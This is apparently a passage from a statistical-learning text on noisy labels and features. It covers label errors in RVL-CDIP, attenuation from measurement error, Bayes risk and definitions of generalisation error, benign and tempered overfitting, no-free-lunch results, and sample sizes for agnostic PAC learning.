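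A second audit shows which types of document get mistaken for which. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types of document. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had seven student volunteers inspect every page over about two years. They judged 10.5% of the labels wrong. About half of the mislabeled pages fit none of the 16 types, and most of the rest belong to another of the types. The error rate ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Of the pages labeled as letters that received a new label, 83.9% were relabeled as memos.

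The best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, which no model could reach without reproducing most of the wrong labels. Larson and Leach found that one way models do this is by using the identification code that lawyers had stamped on nearly every page. The code is related to where the page was filed, and therefore to its original label. Erasing the codes from test pages lowered image models' accuracy by 12 to 18 points on pages that fit no type, fit several or were ambiguous, but by only 2 to 4 points on the others.

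They then retrained the models on corrected labels and tested them on about 1,000 documents from other sources. The seven image models' accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points on these documents, but by at most 4.0 points on the original test set, scored with corrected labels. Automatic error detection would have missed much of the problem because it flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability, and a model that has learned the wrong convention assigns high probability to the wrong labels.

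### Misread features

Suppose that all labels are correct, c is unrecorded, and the clerk misreads b in a random 10% of cases. Since b holds half the time, either recorded value of b is correct with probability 0.9. Each cell of the table therefore mixes cases from two cells of the original table. For example, when a holds and b is recorded as absent, 90% of cases lack b and have label 1 with probability 0.3, while the other 10% have b and always have label 1. The probability of label 1 is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37.

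| a | Recorded b | P(y = 1 given the record) | Best prediction | Errors, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.75% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 6.75% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 9.25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.75% |

The Bayes risk rises from 15% to 18.5%, and all four records now occur with both labels. The true b is now effectively a hidden variable, and the recorded b is a proxy for it.

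With a misreading rate of r, the probability in the third row is 0.3 + 0.7r, which passes one half when r exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Above that rate, the best rule is "a", which is wrong in 25% of cases. This equals the Bayes risk when b is missing from the records, so b no longer lowers the error rate when it is misread this often.

### Noise in a numerical feature flattens the slope

Suppose that y = 2x + e, where the feature x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the remainder e has mean 0 and variance 1. Instead of x, the records contain a reading w = x + u. The error u has mean 0 and variance 0.25, and x, e and u are independent and normally distributed. The slope of the best straight line for predicting y from w is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w:

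slope = 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. A high reading is usually due partly to a high true value and partly to a positive error. For a reading w, the true value is on average only 0.8w, so the average label is 2 × 0.8w = 1.6w. The true value still has variance 0.2 for a given reading, which adds 2² × 0.2 = 0.8 to the label's variance around the line, raising it from 1 to 1.8. More data would give a more precise estimate of the 1.6 slope, but would not bring it closer to 2.

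If the label y, rather than the input, had an independent measurement error of variance 0.25, the slope would stay at 2 and the variance around the line would rise to 1.25.

Attenuation also depends on how the feature error arises. In the classical model above, the error is independent of the true value. The statistician Joseph Berkson described a different situation in 1950, in which the error is independent of the recorded value. For example, a study of air pollution may give all residents of a district the district's average exposure, while their true exposures scatter around it. Then x = w + u, and

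y = 2x + e = 2w + (2u + e).

The slope is still 2, because the term in brackets is unrelated to w. Its variance is 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2, so Berkson error makes predictions less precise without biasing the slope. A curved law does change under Berkson error, because the average label at w is the average of the law over all the true values recorded as w.

### The best predictor and the true law

The slope of 1.6 is right for predicting y from a noisy reading, even though it misdescribes how y depends on x. In *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, Carroll, Delaigle and Hall distinguish the true law, which gives the average label for each true value, from the average label for each reading. They note that if future readings have the same kind of error as the training data, the error rarely needs correcting, because an ordinary fit to the noisy data estimates the average label for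 each reading, which is what prediction requires.

Predicting what would happen if somebody changed x requires the true law. So does comparing results between instruments, or making predictions from features that are more accurate than those in the training data. The table shows the mean squared error of both slopes in the example.

| Slope | Accurate feature in use | Noisy feature in use |
|---|---|---|
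| 1.6 (best for noisy readings) | 1.16 | 1.80 |
| 2 (true law) | 1.00 | 2.00 |

*Online Learning of Noisy Data* (Cesa-Bianchi, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2010) describes a medical case in which the training features are noisier than those used for prediction. To collect many examples for an automated diagnosis system, researchers might use low-dose CT scans, because more people will agree to a scan with less radiation. A patient with a suspected serious illness will then have a sharper, standard scan. A predictor fitted to the low-dose scans would react too weakly to what the standard scan shows, like the slope of 1.6 applied to accurate values. A test on held-out low-dose scans would not reveal this, because the attenuated predictor is the best one for those scans.

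The training data can also be less noisy than the data used for prediction. In a nutrition study by the American Cancer Society, about 185,000 adults completed a food questionnaire once, and a sub-study of 598 people completed it twice. The average of two questionnaires is less noisy than one, so a curve fitted to the averages would be too steep for the main study. Carroll and colleagues adjust the curve for the difference in noise. When they estimated protein intake from random subsamples of 100 people, the variance of their curve was 45% lower than that of an ordinary fit to single questionnaires. Their method requires an estimate of the error in future readings because, they point out, the data do not determine the right predictor without one.

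### What it takes to recover the true law

The fitted slope in the linear example is the average of wy divided by the average of w². The error leaves the average of wy at 2 but raises the average of w² from 1 to 1.25. If the error variance is known, subtracting it from 1.25 restores the correct slope. Another way is to take a second independent reading w′ of each case and replace the average of w² with the average of ww′. That average is 1 because the two errors are unrelated, so the slope is again 2. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use both corrections to learn linear predictors with many features under squared loss.

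The correction is impossible in this example with a single reading and an unknown error variance. A slope of 2 with noisy readings produces exactly the same data as a slope of 1.6 with accurate readings and a variance of 1.8 around the line. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a similar result for linear predictors and nearly all common loss functions when an adversary chooses the data. If the learner knows nothing about the noise and sees one noisy copy of each case, the adversary can keep its average loss permanently above that of the best predictor.

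Knowing the error distribution is not always enough, either, when the true law may be any smooth curve, because noise in the feature blurs the curve's details. Suppose the curve contains a small wave, and the true values are spread evenly over a wide range. Cases with the same reading then come from both crests and troughs, so the wave is fainter in their average label. Normal error with variance σ² multiplies the height of a wave with angular frequency t by exp(−σ²t²/2). With σ² = 0.25, a wave that completes one cycle per unit of x keeps 0.7% of its height, and one that completes two cycles keeps about three parts in a billion. To recover the curve, a learner has to magnify what remains of these waves, which also magnifies the sampling error.

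Fan and Truong (1993), in *Nonparametric Regression with Errors in Variables*, proved that the best achievable rate of learning depends on how quickly such factors shrink as t grows. They distinguish "ordinary smooth" errors, for which the factors fall like a power of t, from "super smooth" errors, for which the factors fall exponentially. The double exponential distribution is ordinary smooth. With the same variance as before, it would leave 17% of the first wave and 5% of the second. The normal distribution, which is usually assumed for measurement error, is super smooth.

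When the errors are super smooth and each case has a single reading, the estimate improves only with the logarithm of the sample size, which *Gaussian Processes with Errors in Variables* (2019) describes as highly inefficient for practical purposes. If the error of the estimate shrinks like 1/log n, halving it means squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand cases to a million. With accurate features and a curve that has two bounded derivatives, the usual rate is n^(−2/5), and halving the error takes less than six times as many cases. Fan and Truong's lower bound applies to every estimator, so no method can beat it without further assumptions. The strong assumption that the law is a straight line does help, because then only the line's slope and height need correcting.

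### Learning logical rules from misread features

Learning theorists have studied the same problem for yes-or-no features under the name attribute noise. The learner sees correct labels but misread features, and has to find a rule that is accurate on the true features. *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability* (Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, 2001) traces the subject to Shackelford and Volper, who in 1988 studied rules that hold when every condition on at least one of several short lists is met. In Shackelford and Volper's model, every feature is misread at the same known rate.

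Goldman and Sloane (1992) showed in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?* that an algorithm can learn a single list of conditions without knowing the noise rate, as long as the rate is the same for all features and below one half. But if each feature has its own unknown rate and these rates may exceed 2ε, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε.

A small example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose there are two features, s and t, and the label is s, a fair coin toss. The clerk misreads s in 10% of cases. The clerk always reads t correctly, but t differs from the true s in 10% of cases, independently of the misreadings. In the records, each feature then disagrees with the label 10% of the time, independently of the other. If s and t exchange roles, so that the label is t, the records look exactly the same. But the two rules give different answers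 in the 10% of cases where the true s and t differ, so any rule the learner picks must err in at least 5% of cases in one of the two situations.

If the clerk misread both features at the same rate, the ambiguity would disappear, because the feature that agrees with the label more often would be the right one. Knowing the separate rates would also resolve it. The ambiguity would not matter if the learner only had to predict labels from features with the same misreadings as the training data, because the recorded s and the recorded t would then predict the label equally well.

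Some rules remain hard to learn even when the noise distribution is fully known. Suppose the label is the parity of k features, each an independent fair coin toss, and a clerk misreads each feature independently with probability 10%. Each misreading flips the parity, so the parity of the readings matches the label with probability ½(1 + 0.8ᵏ). This is 55% for ten features and 50.0007% for fifty. Bshouty and colleagues proved that when the features are uniformly distributed, parity rules can't be learned from any reasonable number of examples unless some single pattern of misreadings, such as no misreadings at all, has a substantial probability.

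### What repeated readings can remove

The error caused by misread features is part of the Bayes risk, so reducing it requires new measurements. Averaging m readings with independent errors divides the error variance by m, so enough readings can recover the true value to any desired precision.

The readings of one case often share part of their error, though. A patient's blood pressure may be raised throughout a clinic visit, however often the nurse measures it. In the linear example, suppose that 0.05 of the 0.25 error variance comes from a disturbance that is the same for all readings of a case but varies between cases. If v is the error variance of the averaged reading, the variance of the label around the best line is 1 + 4v/(1 + v).

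| Readings per case | All error independent | Part of the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.19 |

One reading per case is not enough to distinguish the two columns. The spread between repeated readings does not reveal the shared part either, because that part is the same in all of them. An error that is identical for all cases, such as a scale that always shows two kilograms too much, does not harm prediction as long as the same scale is used, because it only shifts the fitted line.

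Extra readings in the training data help a learner estimate the true law, but the error on new cases depends on how accurate the readings of those cases are. In the misread-b example, the Bayes risk is 15% plus 0.35 times the misreading rate. If three clerks read b independently and the majority decides, the misreading rate falls from 10% to 2.8% and the Bayes risk from 18.5% to 16.0%, but only if they do this for every new case.

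Voting also works for labels, where it is needed only for the data. If three clerks each flip 10% of labels at random, their majority label is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If all three ignore c, they produce the same wrong labels as one clerk would, and their perfect agreement makes the labels look more trustworthy than they are. Volkov and colleagues likewise note that majority voting in crowdsourced annotation reduces random errors but not systematic ones. They acknowledge that their own project has this weakness, because all annotators use one table of class definitions, and a mistake in a class's definition affects every image of that class.

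Finding an error that annotators share takes a different kind of evidence. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", but the snake is a sidewinder. Non-experts can hardly tell the two species apart, so more votes from similar annotators would probably not have corrected the label. The team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah.

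## What does generalisation error mean when no predictor can be perfect?

When the hypothesis class contains a target function, an ideal learner makes no errors on its training sample and none on fresh cases. Missing features and misread records remove this simple standard of success. An error rate of 17% may then be close to the best possible or far from it. "Generalisation error" also becomes ambiguous, because authors use the term for at least four quantities, which are all zero for the ideal learner but differ under noise:

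- the risk, or expected loss on a fresh case, which is how the textbook chapter *Generalization* uses the term;
- the generalisation gap, which is the risk minus the error on the training sample;
- the excess risk over the best rule in the hypothesis class;
- the excess risk over the Bayes predictor.

Suppose that model A predicts loan repayment from files on which even the best possible predictor errs in 15% of cases. Model B reads printed digits, a task for which a perfect rule exists, but the best rule in model B's hypothesis class errs in 4% of cases.

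| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | 15% | 0% |
| Best risk in the class | 15% | 4% |
| Training error | 16% | 0% |
| Risk | 17% | 5% |
| Generalisation gap | 1 point | 5 points |
| Excess over the best rule in the class | 2 points | 1 point |
| Excess over the Bayes predictor | 2 points | 5 points |

Model B has the lower risk and comes closer to the best rule in its class, but model A has the smaller gap to the Bayes predictor. With model A, the bank's losses depend on the full risk of 17%, though a better learning method could remove at most 2 points of it, compared with all 5 points for model B.

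The risk and the excess over the Bayes predictor always rank two models for the same problem the same way, because the two quantities differ by a constant. The gap may rank them differently. In the three-condition example with c unrecorded, a rule that always answers 0 errs on average in 40% of both training and fresh cases. Its gap is therefore zero, but it is much worse than "a and b", which errs in 15%.

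Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, splits the excess over the Bayes predictor into estimation error, the excess over the best rule in the class, and approximation error, the excess of that best rule over the Bayes predictor. Model B has 1 point of estimation error and 4 points of approximation error, so more data could remove only 1 point unless the class also grows. This split is hard to compute in practice because, as Sutherland notes, there is usually no clear way to estimate the approximation error or the Bayes risk from data.

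### Squared loss

Under squared loss, the best prediction at x is the average label there, m(x) = E[y|x]. To see what any other predictor h loses, write its error as

y − h(x) = (y − m(x)) + (m(x) − h(x)).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the labels that occur at x gives

E[(y − h(x))² | x] = Var(y|x) + (m(x) − h(x))² + 2(m(x) − h(x)) · E[y − m(x) | x].

The last term is zero because, given x, m(x) − h(x) is a fixed number and the deviations of y from m(x) average to zero. The risk is therefore the irreducible variance plus the mean squared distance between the predictor and the conditional mean.

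This argument holds only if the learner did not use the label y to choose h. On a training case it did, so h(x) tends to lie on the same side of m(x) as y does, which makes the cross term negative. If the learner reproduces every training label, the cross term cancels the other two terms and the training error is zero. Training error can therefore fall below the irreducible variance, although risk cannot. *Error decomposition*, a teaching page from EPFL, warns that a reported test error below this level comes from either luck on a small test set or an information leak.

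The distance from the conditional mean depends on the training sample. Let h̄(x) be the average prediction at x over all training samples of a given size. The same argument, now averaging over training samples, gives

E[(m(x) − h(x))²] = (m(x) − h̄(x))² + Var(h(x)).

The first term on the right is the squared bias, where bias is how far the average fit is from m(x). The second is the variance of the predictions, which measures how much the fit changes from one training sample to another. According to EPFL, trouble with the formula most often comes from confusing the average over fresh labels with the average over training samples.

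For example, suppose a learner has seen ten past cases with only condition a, where the label is 1 with probability 0.3. The irreducible variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table compares four ways of predicting the next label.

| Prediction | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of one past case | 0 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Share of 1s among the ten | 0 | 0.021 | 0.231 |
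| Share of 1s after adding one invented 1 and one invented 0 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.226 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |

The invented cases pull the estimate towards one half. This adds a little bias but removes more variance, so the loss falls. With a thousand past cases, the choice would hardly matter.

Label noise contributes to the loss twice. Noise in the fresh label adds 0.21 whatever the learner does. Noise in the training labels makes the predictions vary, and averaging ten labels reduces this second contribution to 0.021.

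### Yes-or-no labels

For error rates, write b for the Bayes predictor and p(x) for the probability of label 1. At any x, b errs with probability min(p(x), 1 − p(x)), and the opposite answer errs with probability max(p(x), 1 − p(x)). The difference is |2p(x) − 1|. A rule h that agrees with b at x loses nothing there, so

risk of h − Bayes risk = E[|2p(x) − 1| · 1{h(x) ≠ b(x)}],

where the last factor is 1 where the two rules differ and 0 elsewhere.

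In the three-condition example, the weight |2p(x) − 1| is 0.4 on the mixed records, where exactly one of a and b holds, and 1 on the other two. The rule "a or b" differs from the Bayes predictor on both mixed records, which make up half of all cases, so its excess error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. A rule that always answers 0 differs from the Bayes predictor in only a quarter of cases, but the label is certain in those cases, so its excess error is 25 percentage points.

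A wrong probability estimate can also leave the classification error unchanged. Suppose the true probability of label 1 on a mixed record is 0.3. A learner that estimates 0.49 still predicts 0, so its error rate on that record is 30%, the lowest possible. An estimate of 0.51 would change the prediction to 1 and raise the error rate to 70%. Under squared loss, the two estimates would be almost equally bad.

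### Why zero training error stops being a sign of success

In a realizable problem, the target function makes no training errors, so a learner has good reason to look for a rule that makes none. In the three-condition example, the best rule errs in 15% of cases. The chance that it makes no errors on 100 training cases is 0.85¹⁰⁰, or less than one in ten million, so a rule that fits all 100 labels must have fitted noise as well.

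With only four possible records, a rule that matches every label would almost never exist, because identical records would have conflicting labels. When records are detailed, each input usually occurs once, so a flexible learner can fit any labels. Researchers call this interpolating the data.

An interpolating learner has zero training error, so the gap between its risk and its training error equals its risk. This gap is at least the Bayes risk, even if the learner predicts as well as possible. A theorem that only limits the size of the gap therefore cannot distinguish good interpolating learners from bad ones. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) shows this for two well-known families of such theorems.

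### The cost of copying past labels

The simplest way to use memorised data is to find a matching past case and copy its label. The copied label and the new case's label are independent draws with the same probability p(x) of being 1, so they differ with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)). In the three-condition example, copying is wrong in 21% of all cases, the same rate as the randomised rule that imitates the frequencies, while the Bayes predictor is wrong in 15%. More data does not lower the error rate of a learner that copies a single label.

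A learner can do better by taking a majority vote among several matching cases.

| Matching past cases that vote | Chance of a wrong majority on a mixed record | Error rate over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 16.6% |
| 101 | about 0.001% | 15.0% |

A majority prediction is "wrong" here if it differs from the Bayes predictor's. Nikolaou gives the general formula for a learner's excess error over the Bayes predictor. Let π(x) be the probability that the learner's prediction at x differs from its most frequent prediction there. The excess error is the average over x of |2p(x) − 1|, multiplied by π(x) where the most frequent prediction is right and by 1 − π(x) where it is wrong.

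Variation between training samples can therefore reduce the error rate where the typical prediction is wrong, whereas under squared loss it always increases the expected error. For example, the biased clerk records 40% of true 0s as 1. A learner that copies one label gives the worse answer on a mixed record 58% of the time, while a learner that takes a majority vote among 101 labels gives the worse answer about 95% of the time.

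If no past case matches exactly, a learner can copy the label of the most similar one, which is called the nearest-neighbour rule. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, as the sample grows, the rule's risk approaches the same value, E[2p(x)(1 − p(x))], provided that p(x) changes smoothly with x. They also bounded this value using the Bayes risk R\*. Write r(x) for the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), so that R\* is the average of r(x). Then

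E[2r(x)(1 − r(x))] = 2R\* − 2E[r(x)²] ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*),

because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. When the Bayes risk is 15%, the bound is 25.5%.

In the running example, copying errs in 21% of cases, which is below the bound because the uncertainty is concentrated in half of the cases. If a clerk instead flips 15% of all labels at random, the uncertainty is spread evenly and copying errs in exactly 25.5% of cases. Copying does as well as the Bayes predictor when every label is either certain or a fair coin toss. If half of all labels were coin tosses and the rest were certain, both rules would err in 25% of cases, since no answer to a coin toss is better than another.

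### When fitting noise exactly is harmless

Some learners fit every noisy label and still predict almost as well as the Bayes predictor. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm linear rule with more features than training cases. Many sets of weights then fit all the labels exactly, and the minimum-norm rule uses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

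To see how the rule can fit noise without harm, suppose that each of n = 100 training cases has one informative feature with variance 1 and p = 10,000 minor features, each with variance 0.0001 and unrelated to the label. All features are independent and normally distributed. Any two cases then have nearly perpendicular vectors of minor features. Adjusting the weights of these features can therefore shift the rule's prediction for one training case by exactly that case's noise, while hardly changing its predictions for other cases.

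The minor features of a new case are also nearly perpendicular to those of every training case, so the 100 adjustments add a random error to its prediction with a variance of only about n/p = 1% of the noise variance. Error in the estimated weight of the informative feature adds about another 1/n = 1%. With only 1,000 minor features, the adjustments would add about 10%.

The general result uses the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the data along uncorrelated directions. After the k largest are set aside, the effective rank of the rest is

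R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k),

which equals the number of remaining directions if they all have the same variance. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² adds

σ² (k/n + n/R_k)

to the risk, where k is the smallest number of directions such that the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n times the largest of them. In the example, k = 1 and R_k = 10,000, which gives the same two contributions of 1%. The total variance of the features must also be small compared with n, or the rule will shrink the weight of the informative feature too much.

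*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) points out that replacing one training case can still noticeably change an interpolating rule of this kind, but mostly in directions that have little effect on its average error.

If the distribution of the features stays fixed while the sample grows, overfitting is harmless only for a narrow range of variances. If the kth variance is proportional to k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), for example, α must be exactly 1 and β must exceed 1. Overfitting is harmless in many more cases when the number of features grows faster than the sample. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, Kondo (2025) found that adding an intercept to a linear classifier imposes further constraints, which are strongest when the labels are noisy.

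Bartlett and colleagues also assume that the average label is a linear function of the features, which makes the best linear rule the Bayes predictor. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the minimum-norm rule is generally worse than the best linear rule by an amount that does not vanish as the dimension grows. A hidden variable can easily cause this failure, because the average label may be a nonlinear function of the recorded features even if the full law, including the hidden variable, is simple.

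### When fitting noise does partial harm

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learners by their risk on a fixed problem as the sample grows without limit. A learner is benign if its risk approaches the Bayes risk, catastrophic if it ends up no better than random guessing (or, for numerical labels, if its loss grows without limit), and tempered if its risk settles in between, as the nearest-neighbour rule's does.

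Part of the evidence comes from kernel regression, which predicts a number from past labels using a kernel, a measure of similarity between cases. Each kernel has a sequence of eigenvalues, which describe how readily it fits patterns of increasing complexity. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, a kernel rule that fits all labels exactly has squared loss ασ², where σ² is the irreducible variance. With α = 1.5, for example, the loss is 1.5 times the best possible. Eigenvalues that fall much faster, such as those of the widely used Gaussian kernel, lead to catastrophic overfitting. A fixed penalty on large weights prevents the exact fit and makes the method benign. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but experiments matched it closely.

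Neural networks showed tempered overfitting in experiments with image classifiers trained to tell animals from vehicles. Some of the training labels were flipped, and the networks fitted every label. More training data did not bring the error on correctly labelled test images down to zero. In the large-sample limit, that error appeared to rise by about one percentage point for each additional point of flipped labels. The nearest-neighbour rule would behave the same way, since it copies flipped labels at the rate they occur in the training data.

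Stopping training early gave much better results. In one experiment, the correct prediction was always 1, and the training labels had noise of variance 1. The network's loss on fresh cases soon came close to the minimum of 1. It began to rise once the training loss fell below 1, which can happen only if the network fits the noise.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a small image network goes through two such stages. Each input in its model contains a signal that determines the correct label and a patch of random noise. At the end of the first stage, the network predicts the correct label for every training case, including the mislabelled ones. Later it uses the noise patches to fit some of the wrong labels, and its error rate on test cases is then at least half the smaller of the two flipping rates. The theorem supports early stopping, but each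 of its test cases contains a noise patch from a training case with some fresh noise added, so memorised patches affect test predictions more than they would if every patch were new.

Theory still covers realistic settings poorly. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than examples.

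Nikolaou compared five interpolating learners on one artificial task. Each input consists of a number from 0 to 7 and sixteen irrelevant yes-or-no features. The correct label is 1 if the number is at least 4, but 20% of labels are flipped at random for even numbers and 10% for odd ones, so the Bayes risk is 15%. All five learners had a training error of 0.1% on 4,096 cases, which is about what one would expect from the few cases that share an input but have different labels.

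| Learner | Excess risk over the Bayes predictor |
|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 points |
| Single decision tree | 13.1 points |

Nikolaou built the memorise-and-smooth learner for this comparison. It returns the recorded label for any input in the training sample, and otherwise takes a majority vote among the training cases with the same number. A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree fits noise, but averaging removes most of it from the forest's predictions on new inputs. All five learners retain essentially the same information about the wrong labels, but they differ in how much those labels affect their predictions on other inputs.

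One can measure this effect by training two copies of a learner on separate samples and counting how often they disagree on fresh inputs. Two random forests disagreed on 1.4% of inputs, although each had an error rate of 15.4%. Two nearest-neighbour rules disagreed on 30%, close to their error rate of 27%. Disagreement therefore indicates a learner's excess risk over the Bayes predictor rather than its total risk, as long as the learner's typical prediction is correct.

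This offers a way to choose between learners without holding out labels. On 15 real datasets with noisy labels, Nikolaou chose the learner whose predictions varied least between two halves of the data. On average, its shortfall from the best candidate was 60% smaller than that of the learner chosen by testing on held-out labels. The method can fail when a candidate is too rigid to represent the Bayes predictor or when label noise favours one class. With the biased clerk, for example, a vote among 101 labels gives very stable predictions that are usually wrong.

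### Error on inputs outside the training sample

Some researchers use a narrower definition of generalisation. Wolpert's *A Mathematical Theory of Generalization* defines it as guessing the output for an input outside the training sample. The corresponding measure, off-training-set error, is a rule's error rate on fresh cases whose inputs are not in the sample. Ordinary risk also includes fresh cases whose inputs already appear in the sample.

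Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that no reasoning from first principles can justify a link between fitting the training sample and predicting well outside it. An example from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) shows why. Suppose three yes-or-no labels are unknown, so there are eight possible cases. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it gets all three labels right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three cases, and none right in one case. If all eight cases are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of one half.

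*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* extends the point to comparisons between methods. Cross-validation chooses the algorithm that does best on held-out parts of the data, and "anti-cross-validation" chooses the one that does worst. Loosely speaking, each has lower off-training-set error than the other for the same number of target functions.

Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006) consider some conclusions drawn from these theorems too pessimistic. In *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, they proved that a rule's off-training-set error differs from its risk by at most the probability that a fresh input already occurs in the sample. If a sample contains few repeated inputs, this probability is likely to be small, and any guarantee about risk also applies to off-training-set error with a small correction. For a dataset of 4,177 abalones with no repeated inputs, the difference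 is at most 3.8 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For 20,000 images of letters with 1,332 repetitions, the limit is 65 points, which is almost useless.

Both results are correct, but they average over different things. Roos and colleagues fix the distribution and consider the samples it could produce, whereas Wolpert's theorems fix the sample and average over target functions. Suppose a rule chosen in advance correctly labels 20 different inputs. If all target functions were equally likely, this would happen about once in a million attempts, and even then the rule would on average be right on only half of the remaining inputs. A guarantee that fails for one sample in a million allows for this. Wolpert (2020) objects in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that researchers know their sample but not the target function, so they should average over target functions. That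 average requires an assumption about how likely each function is, and treating them all as equally likely is also a strong assumption.

Off-training-set error excludes inputs that appear in the training sample. This makes sense when a target function exists, because the learner can look up the labels of those inputs. Under noise, the recorded label is one draw from P(y|x), and a fresh case with the same input may have the other label. In the three-condition example, a modest sample will contain all four records. Off-training-set error is then undefined because no unseen inputs remain, but the learner still has to choose between copying a recorded label and working out which label is more common for that input.

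Past labels at an input also help predict its next label without any assumption linking different inputs. Suppose that p(x) is drawn independently for each input, uniformly between 0 and 1. At an unseen input, every algorithm errs half the time. At an input seen once, copying the label errs one third of the time. At an input seen many times, predicting the majority label errs a quarter of the time, which is the Bayes risk.

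Memorising noisy labels also does more harm when more fresh inputs repeat training inputs. Nikolaou's task has 524,288 possible inputs, so fewer than 1% of fresh cases match one of the 4,096 training cases. On those matches, the memorise-and-smooth learner copies a noisy label and errs about 25% of the time instead of 15%, which accounts for nearly all of its excess risk of 0.1 percentage points. If every fresh input had occurred once in training, the learner would err in about 25% of all cases.

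## Does nondeterminism make a problem unlearnable, or only slower to learn?

For yes-or-no labels, noise never makes a learnable hypothesis class unlearnable, as long as learning means getting close to the best rule in the class. Noise can greatly increase the number of examples needed, though how much depends on the kind of noise. Some problems without noise need just as many examples.

### From near-zero error to near-best error

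A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if some algorithm succeeds on every realizable problem, meaning every problem on which some rule in the class has zero risk. The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. Given enough examples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule with risk at most ε. The number of examples needed may depend on ε and δ, but not on the distribution of the cases.

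No algorithm can meet this standard in the three-condition example with c unrecorded, because every rule is wrong in at least 15% of cases. Agnostic learnability therefore requires the algorithm's risk to be within ε of the lowest risk in the class, rather than near zero, for every joint distribution of features and labels. Unless stated otherwise, ε in this section refers to the excess over the lowest risk in the class.

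Kearns and colleagues adapted this goal from a more general model that David Haussler published in 1992. They added a "touchstone class" of rules to judge the learner against, because closeness to the target may be impossible or undefined. The learner may pick a rule from a larger class. A learner is proper if it always picks a rule from the touchstone class, and improper otherwise.

Agnostic learnability does not guarantee good predictions. A class whose only rule is "always answer 0" is agnostically learnable without any data, even if that rule is wrong in 40% of cases.

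### The VC dimension

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible combination of labels on them. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

For example, d = 1 for rules that label a papaya tasty if its softness is at least some threshold. These rules can give a single papaya either label, but they cannot label the firmer of two papayas tasty and the softer one not tasty. Rectangles in the plane of colour and softness have d = 4, because they can pick out any subset of four points arranged in a diamond. With five points, any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the remaining one, so no rectangle can leave out only that point.

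A class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and the same is true for agnostic learnability. If d is infinite, the inputs may come from a shattered set much larger than the sample. Any combination of labels is then possible on the unseen inputs, so the sample provides no information about those labels. This happens even when every label in the sample is correct.

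Noise does affect the number of examples needed. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) summarises the best possible guarantees for n examples. Leaving out constants and the dependence on δ, the excess risk is d/n in the realizable case and √(d/n) in the agnostic case. Reaching an excess risk of ε therefore takes about d/ε examples in the realizable case and d/ε² in the agnostic case. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,000 and 100,000 examples. Halving ε doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

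### Telling a biased coin from its mirror image

In the realizable case, a learner can discard a rule after a single mistake. A rule that errs in 1% of cases has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no mistakes on 300 examples. Under noise, even the best rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare how many mistakes different rules make.

Suppose all cases have the same record, and the label is 1 with probability either 51% or 49%. The learner must choose between "always 1" and "always 0", and the wrong choice raises the risk by 2 percentage points. This is equivalent to working out which side a slightly biased coin favors. In 100 tosses, the bias shifts the expected number of heads by 1, while chance typically shifts the actual number by about 5, so the majority is right only 58% of the time. In 10,000 tosses, the bias shifts the number by 100 and chance by about 50, so the majority is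 right 98% of the time. Halving the bias would quadruple the number of tosses needed for the same accuracy.

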